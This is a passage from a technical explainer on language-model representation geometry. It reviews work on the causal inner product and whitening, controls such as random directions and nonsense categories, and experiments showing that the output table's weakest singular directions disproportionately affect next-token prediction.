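Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, including plurals, capitals of countries and translations between languages. For each concept, they collected 4 to 63 word pairs that differ in it and averaged the row differences, leaving out one pair at a time. For 26 of the concepts, the differences for the left-out pairs aligned with the average much more closely than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation from a thing to one of its parts, such as "bus" and "seats".

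Most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The larger inner products were mainly between related concepts, such as different verb forms. Park and colleagues then added the male-to-female direction to the final hidden state of prompts such as "Long live the". This raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly changed the odds of "King" against "king".

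This last result adds less than it seems to, because it measures nearly the same orthogonality again. Logits are linear in the final hidden state, so the change in the log-odds of "King" against "king" is the causal inner product of that row difference with the added direction. The test on left-out pairs is better evidence, though more for the existence of concept directions than for whitening.

Whitening helped more in Gemma-2B than in LLaMA-2. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were close to perpendicular under the ordinary dot product too. Whitening mainly helped with the step from frequent to rare words, which had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the dot product separated the concepts only after whitening. An uneven spread of the rows seems a more likely reason for this than the one Park and colleagues suggest, which is that the origin carries meaning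 in Gemma because its input and output tables are tied. Differences between rows don't depend on the origin.

### Right angles without meaning

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes almost everything perpendicular. It reran the code of a follow-up study, in which Park and colleagues examined hierarchies such as mammals within animals, on three kinds of input that should have broken the pattern:

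- **Opposites.** Words for joy had readings near zero on the axis for sadness, where one might expect negative ones.
- **Nonsense.** Five categories of unrelated words, one of them containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", showed the same right angles as real categories. They also formed the same simplices, shapes in which every category sits at its own corner.
- **An untrained output table.** Random rows gave the same geometry as trained ones.

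With at least as many coordinates as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, and the predicted angles then hold for any categories, even invented ones. Real models have far more tokens than coordinates, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. With Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates, their cosine is typically about 0.02. A near-zero cosine between two concepts is therefore weak evidence about the model.

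A reader's comment under the critique points out another problem with the hierarchy plots. The follow-up study computed its axes from the same words it plotted, so mammals were bound to score high on the mammal axis, and nonsense categories were bound to score high on their own axes. This makes the plots uninformative, but it doesn't affect the LLaMA-2 test on left-out pairs, because pairs of unrelated words would not be expected to pass that test.

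### Later evidence on whitening

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, provide some support for whitening. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output table of Gemma 2-2B, after removing rare and meaningless tokens. With whitened rows, the features for "Queen" included one for words like "king" and another for words like "lady". Without whitening, they found no coherent features.

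That contrast rests on hand-picked examples without scores, and two of the people who proposed the causal inner product took part in the work. The contrast may also be due simply to more even variance. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reduce squared error, so it mainly fits the directions with the most variance, and any method that evens out the variance might have helped.

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) includes a control for this. The paper tries to carry concept directions from one language to another in 17 models and four language pairs. Its method whitens both languages with covariances from the output table, fits a rotation between them, and undoes the whitening in the target language. The control stretches by the same amounts, but along random directions. Real whitening beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time and random whitening beat it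 51.0% of the time, each with an average gain in cosine of about 0.001. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to the damping of high-variance directions, but with win rates this close to half, there is hardly any benefit.

This may not be an entirely fair test of the causal inner product. Acharya and colleagues appear to have multiplied differences between hidden states by C^(−1/2). In the theory, that factor multiplies the output rows, and hidden states are multiplied by its inverse, C^(1/2), so that the logits stay the same.

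Another of their results fits the theory better. Concept directions taken from hidden states lay mainly where the output rows vary little, while the row differences for the same kinds of concept tended to lie where the rows vary a lot. The formula predicts this because it multiplies the row difference by C⁻¹ to get the hidden-state direction, and C⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance parts most. On one measure, however, three of the 17 models showed the pattern no more strongly than random directions do.

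*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 contrasts between eight European languages in three models. Most contrasts that shared no language were close to perpendicular. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening alone can cause this, so they looked at the exceptions, which followed known relationships between the languages. Random directions wouldn't produce that pattern, but shared spelling might, because a single token can be a word in several related languages. Comparing the exceptions with those from shuffled word pairs, or from words with no shared spelling, would help show whether it does.

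The best argument for whitening so far is algebraic, that it removes arbitrary stretches. It is still unclear whether whitening also brings out meaning better than other ways of evening out the variance. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A claim that two concepts are perpendicular should therefore specify the inner product used.

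### Comparing the predictions themselves

Under the causal inner product, the squared length of a change to a hidden state is the squared distance it moves the logits, divided by the number of tokens, as Xu (2026) shows in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. Whitening therefore counts a rare token as much as a likely one, although the prediction depends almost entirely on the few tokens with a real chance of coming next.

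Xu distinguishes the two ways of counting. Let δᵢ be the change in the logit of token *i*, after subtracting the average change over all tokens. Let *p* and *p*′ be the probabilities before and after the change.

- Logit distance: *D* = Σ δᵢ²
- Prediction change: *K* = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ′), the KL divergence
- Prediction change for small steps: *K* ≈ ½ Σ *p*ᵢ(δᵢ − m)², where m = Σ *p*ᵢδᵢ

The last formula is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. All three lines give zero when the same amount is added to every logit, because that doesn't change the prediction.

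Suppose a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass", and a change raises one logit by *e* and lowers the other by *e*. The logit distance is 2*e*² and the prediction change is about *e*²/2. With *e* = 0.1, these are 0.02 and 0.005, and the exact KL divergence is 0.00499. If the change instead moves the logits of two tokens with probability 0.00001 each, the logit distance is still 0.02, but the prediction change is only 0.0000001.

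Both measures can also be written as weighted sums, over pairs of tokens, of the squared change in each pair's log-odds. Logit distance weights all pairs equally, while the prediction change weights each pair by the product of its two tokens' probabilities. Llama 3.1 has 128,256 tokens, which form about 8.2 billion pairs, and nearly all of these include at least one token that has almost no chance of coming next.

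In the opening example, the step (2, 0) moves the logits a distance of 10.7 and changes the prediction by 0.013. The step (0, −2) moves the logits a distance of only 2 but changes the prediction by 0.13, ten times as much. These changes are measured with the exact KL divergence because the small-step formula is inaccurate for steps this long. For (2, 0), it would give 0.033 instead of 0.013.

KL divergence suits questions about what the model will predict next, but logit distance is better for finding out what a hidden state contains. KL divergence depends on the text, so the same change to a hidden state can affect the prediction after one sentence but not after another. It also leaves out information in the logits of improbable tokens, which may be why the student models that Nielsen and colleagues trained on KL divergence lost most of their teacher's bird attributes.

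### The directions the output table amplifies least

Each direction in the singular value decomposition of the output table has a singular value, which is how far a step of length one along it moves the logits. In the three-token example, the largest is 1.75 and the smallest is 0.33. The direction with the smallest singular value, about (0.36, −0.93), accounts for 87% of the squared difference between the rows for "cup" and "glass". A step of length 2 along it lowers the probability of "cup" from 0.62 to 0.39 and makes "glass" the most likely token, a prediction change of 0.11. A step of the same length along the direction with the largest singular value, (0.93, 0.36), produces a prediction change of only 0.03.

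Xu tested whether real models behave like this, using seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Each read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens, 512 of them for calibration and 1,024 for measurement. The experiment had four steps:

1. Move the final gains into the output table, subtract its mean row, and compute the singular directions.
2. Rank the directions from strongest to weakest and split the ranking into twenty equal bands, so that the bottom band holds the weakest 5%.
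3. In each document's final hidden state, replace the part that lies in one band with its average over the calibration documents.
4. Make the same replacement in eight random sets of as many directions, and scale each random change to the length of the band's change.

In every model, changes in the bottom band moved the logits only 0.09 to 0.29 times as far as random changes did, but their effect on the prediction was several times larger than that of random changes, for example 3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models. They changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of documents, compared with 10% to 29% for random changes.

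To locate the effect, Xu divided the prediction change by the logit distance and compared this ratio with its value for random changes. The ratio stayed within about a factor of two of the random value through most of the twenty bands, then rose steeply in the last few. It was highest in the bottom band in all ten models and in all 56 further combinations of model, text position and type of text, which included code and instruction-tuned models.

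Removing the bottom band raised the loss more than its logit distance suggests, but removing the top band raised it at least as much in nine of the ten models. The bottom band affects the loss by changing the few logits that matter to the prediction, while the top band does so by changing the logits by a large amount.

### Where the average comes from

Documents vary widely around this average. The bottom band had more effect per unit of logit distance than random changes in 83% to 93% of documents, but its total effect on the prediction was larger in only 47% to 68%. For the loss on the actual next token, the median document showed almost no excess over random changes, and the tenth of documents with the largest excess accounted for 63% to 115% of the total excess. The share can be above 100% because the excess in the other documents added up to less than zero.

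Xu traced these documents to the two most probable tokens. The bottom band holds 5% of the directions, so it would contain 5% of the squared length of the difference between the two tokens' rows if that difference had no preferred direction. The actual share averaged several times 5%, and the loss rose above the loss from random changes only where the share exceeded 5%.

Word frequency explains much of this. For pairs of tokens drawn according to how often the models predict them, the share of their difference that lay along the weak directions was 7 to 11 times the share for pairs drawn evenly from the vocabulary. For the two leading candidates, it was 1.3 to 1.6 times the share for the frequency-weighted pairs. So the weak directions mostly separate common tokens from each other, and the candidates in a given text differ along them somewhat more than other common tokens do.

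This is consistent with the filter of Wu and colleagues, which improves measures of text similarity partly by discarding the weakest directions. A direction that helps a model choose between "a" and "the" can be essential for predicting the next token but add noise when comparing the topics of two documents.

Replacing part of a hidden state with an average may produce a state that never occurs naturally, so Xu also swapped parts between documents. Each document was paired with a donor whose most likely token was the first document's second most likely. In nine of the ten models, swapping the bottom band closed a median of 15% to 54% of the gap in log-odds between the two documents, beyond what equally long random swaps achieved. Randomly chosen donors produced no such shift. In the tenth model, Qwen3-8B, the result was in the same direction but too uncertain to count.

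Training may push these distinctions into the weak directions. In the theory of Zhao and colleagues, the gap between tokens that can and can't follow a context keeps growing during training, while the odds among plausible tokens stay finite. Xu suggests that the growing gaps end up in the strong directions and the finite odds in the weak ones. The measurements support only the claim about the weak directions.

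### What happens when the weak directions are removed

A common way to compress a matrix is to drop its smallest singular directions, which keeps the matrix as close as possible to the original. Xu applied this to the output table without retraining, and compared three ways of choosing which 20% of the directions to drop:

| Directions dropped | Result |
|---|---|
| Smallest singular values | Loss 0.11 to 1.24 higher than with random directions |
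| Smallest expected prediction change | Loss 0.07 to 0.28 lower than with random directions |
| Smallest logit error on real hidden states | Lowest loss in nine of the ten models |

At this level, dropping the smallest singular values moved the logits less than random dropping in every model but increased the loss more. Part of the reason is that in eight of the models, the hidden states varied so much in the bottom band that the band's changes had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of random ones. Xu didn't scale the changes to equal length in this test, so the extra loss reflects both longer changes and more sensitive directions.

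The last row shows that distance can work well when measured on real hidden states. That method still minimises logit distance without using probabilities, but its result depends on how far actual states extend along each direction, whereas singular values depend only on the weights. Xu's warning therefore applies most strongly to rankings computed from the weights alone.

### A procedure for measuring distance by its effect

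1. **Choose the outcome of interest.** For the whole next-token prediction, use KL divergence. For a choice between two tokens, use the change in their log-odds, and for accuracy on real text, use the change in loss. If the question is about generated text, generate some. Marinov and colleagues found that adding language directions shifted the log-odds as expected but gave only limited control over what the models wrote.

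2. **Measure the change on many texts.** Report the median and the spread along with the average, because a few texts can supply most of the effect.

3. **Include random directions of equal length.** To make one, draw a number from a normal distribution for each coordinate, then scale the result to the length of the change under test. Apply it to the same hidden state. Suppose a step along a "politeness" direction gives a KL divergence of 0.05, and twenty random steps give between 0.01 and 0.06. The direction then has no unusual influence on the prediction, even if it tracks politeness perfectly. When testing a set of directions, compare it with random sets of the same size.

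4. **Give claims about angles their own controls.** Repeat the analysis with shuffled word pairs, nonsense categories and an untrained output table. If the method whitens the vectors, also apply the same stretches along random directions, as Acharya and colleagues did. A pattern that survives all of these changes comes from the method.

5. **Limit the claim to the layer tested.** After the final hidden state, no later layer can compensate for a change. At an earlier layer, the rest of the model can amplify it or cancel it, so the change has to go in at that layer and the remaining layers have to run. Acharya and colleagues added parts of concept directions at four layers in the second half of several models. In Gemma-2-2B, the part along the output table's high-variance directions raised perplexity by 4.8%, and the part along its low-variance directions by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the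 same order, but Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B did not. Xu measured only the final hidden state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the sensitivity of the weak directions at earlier layers still needs its own test.
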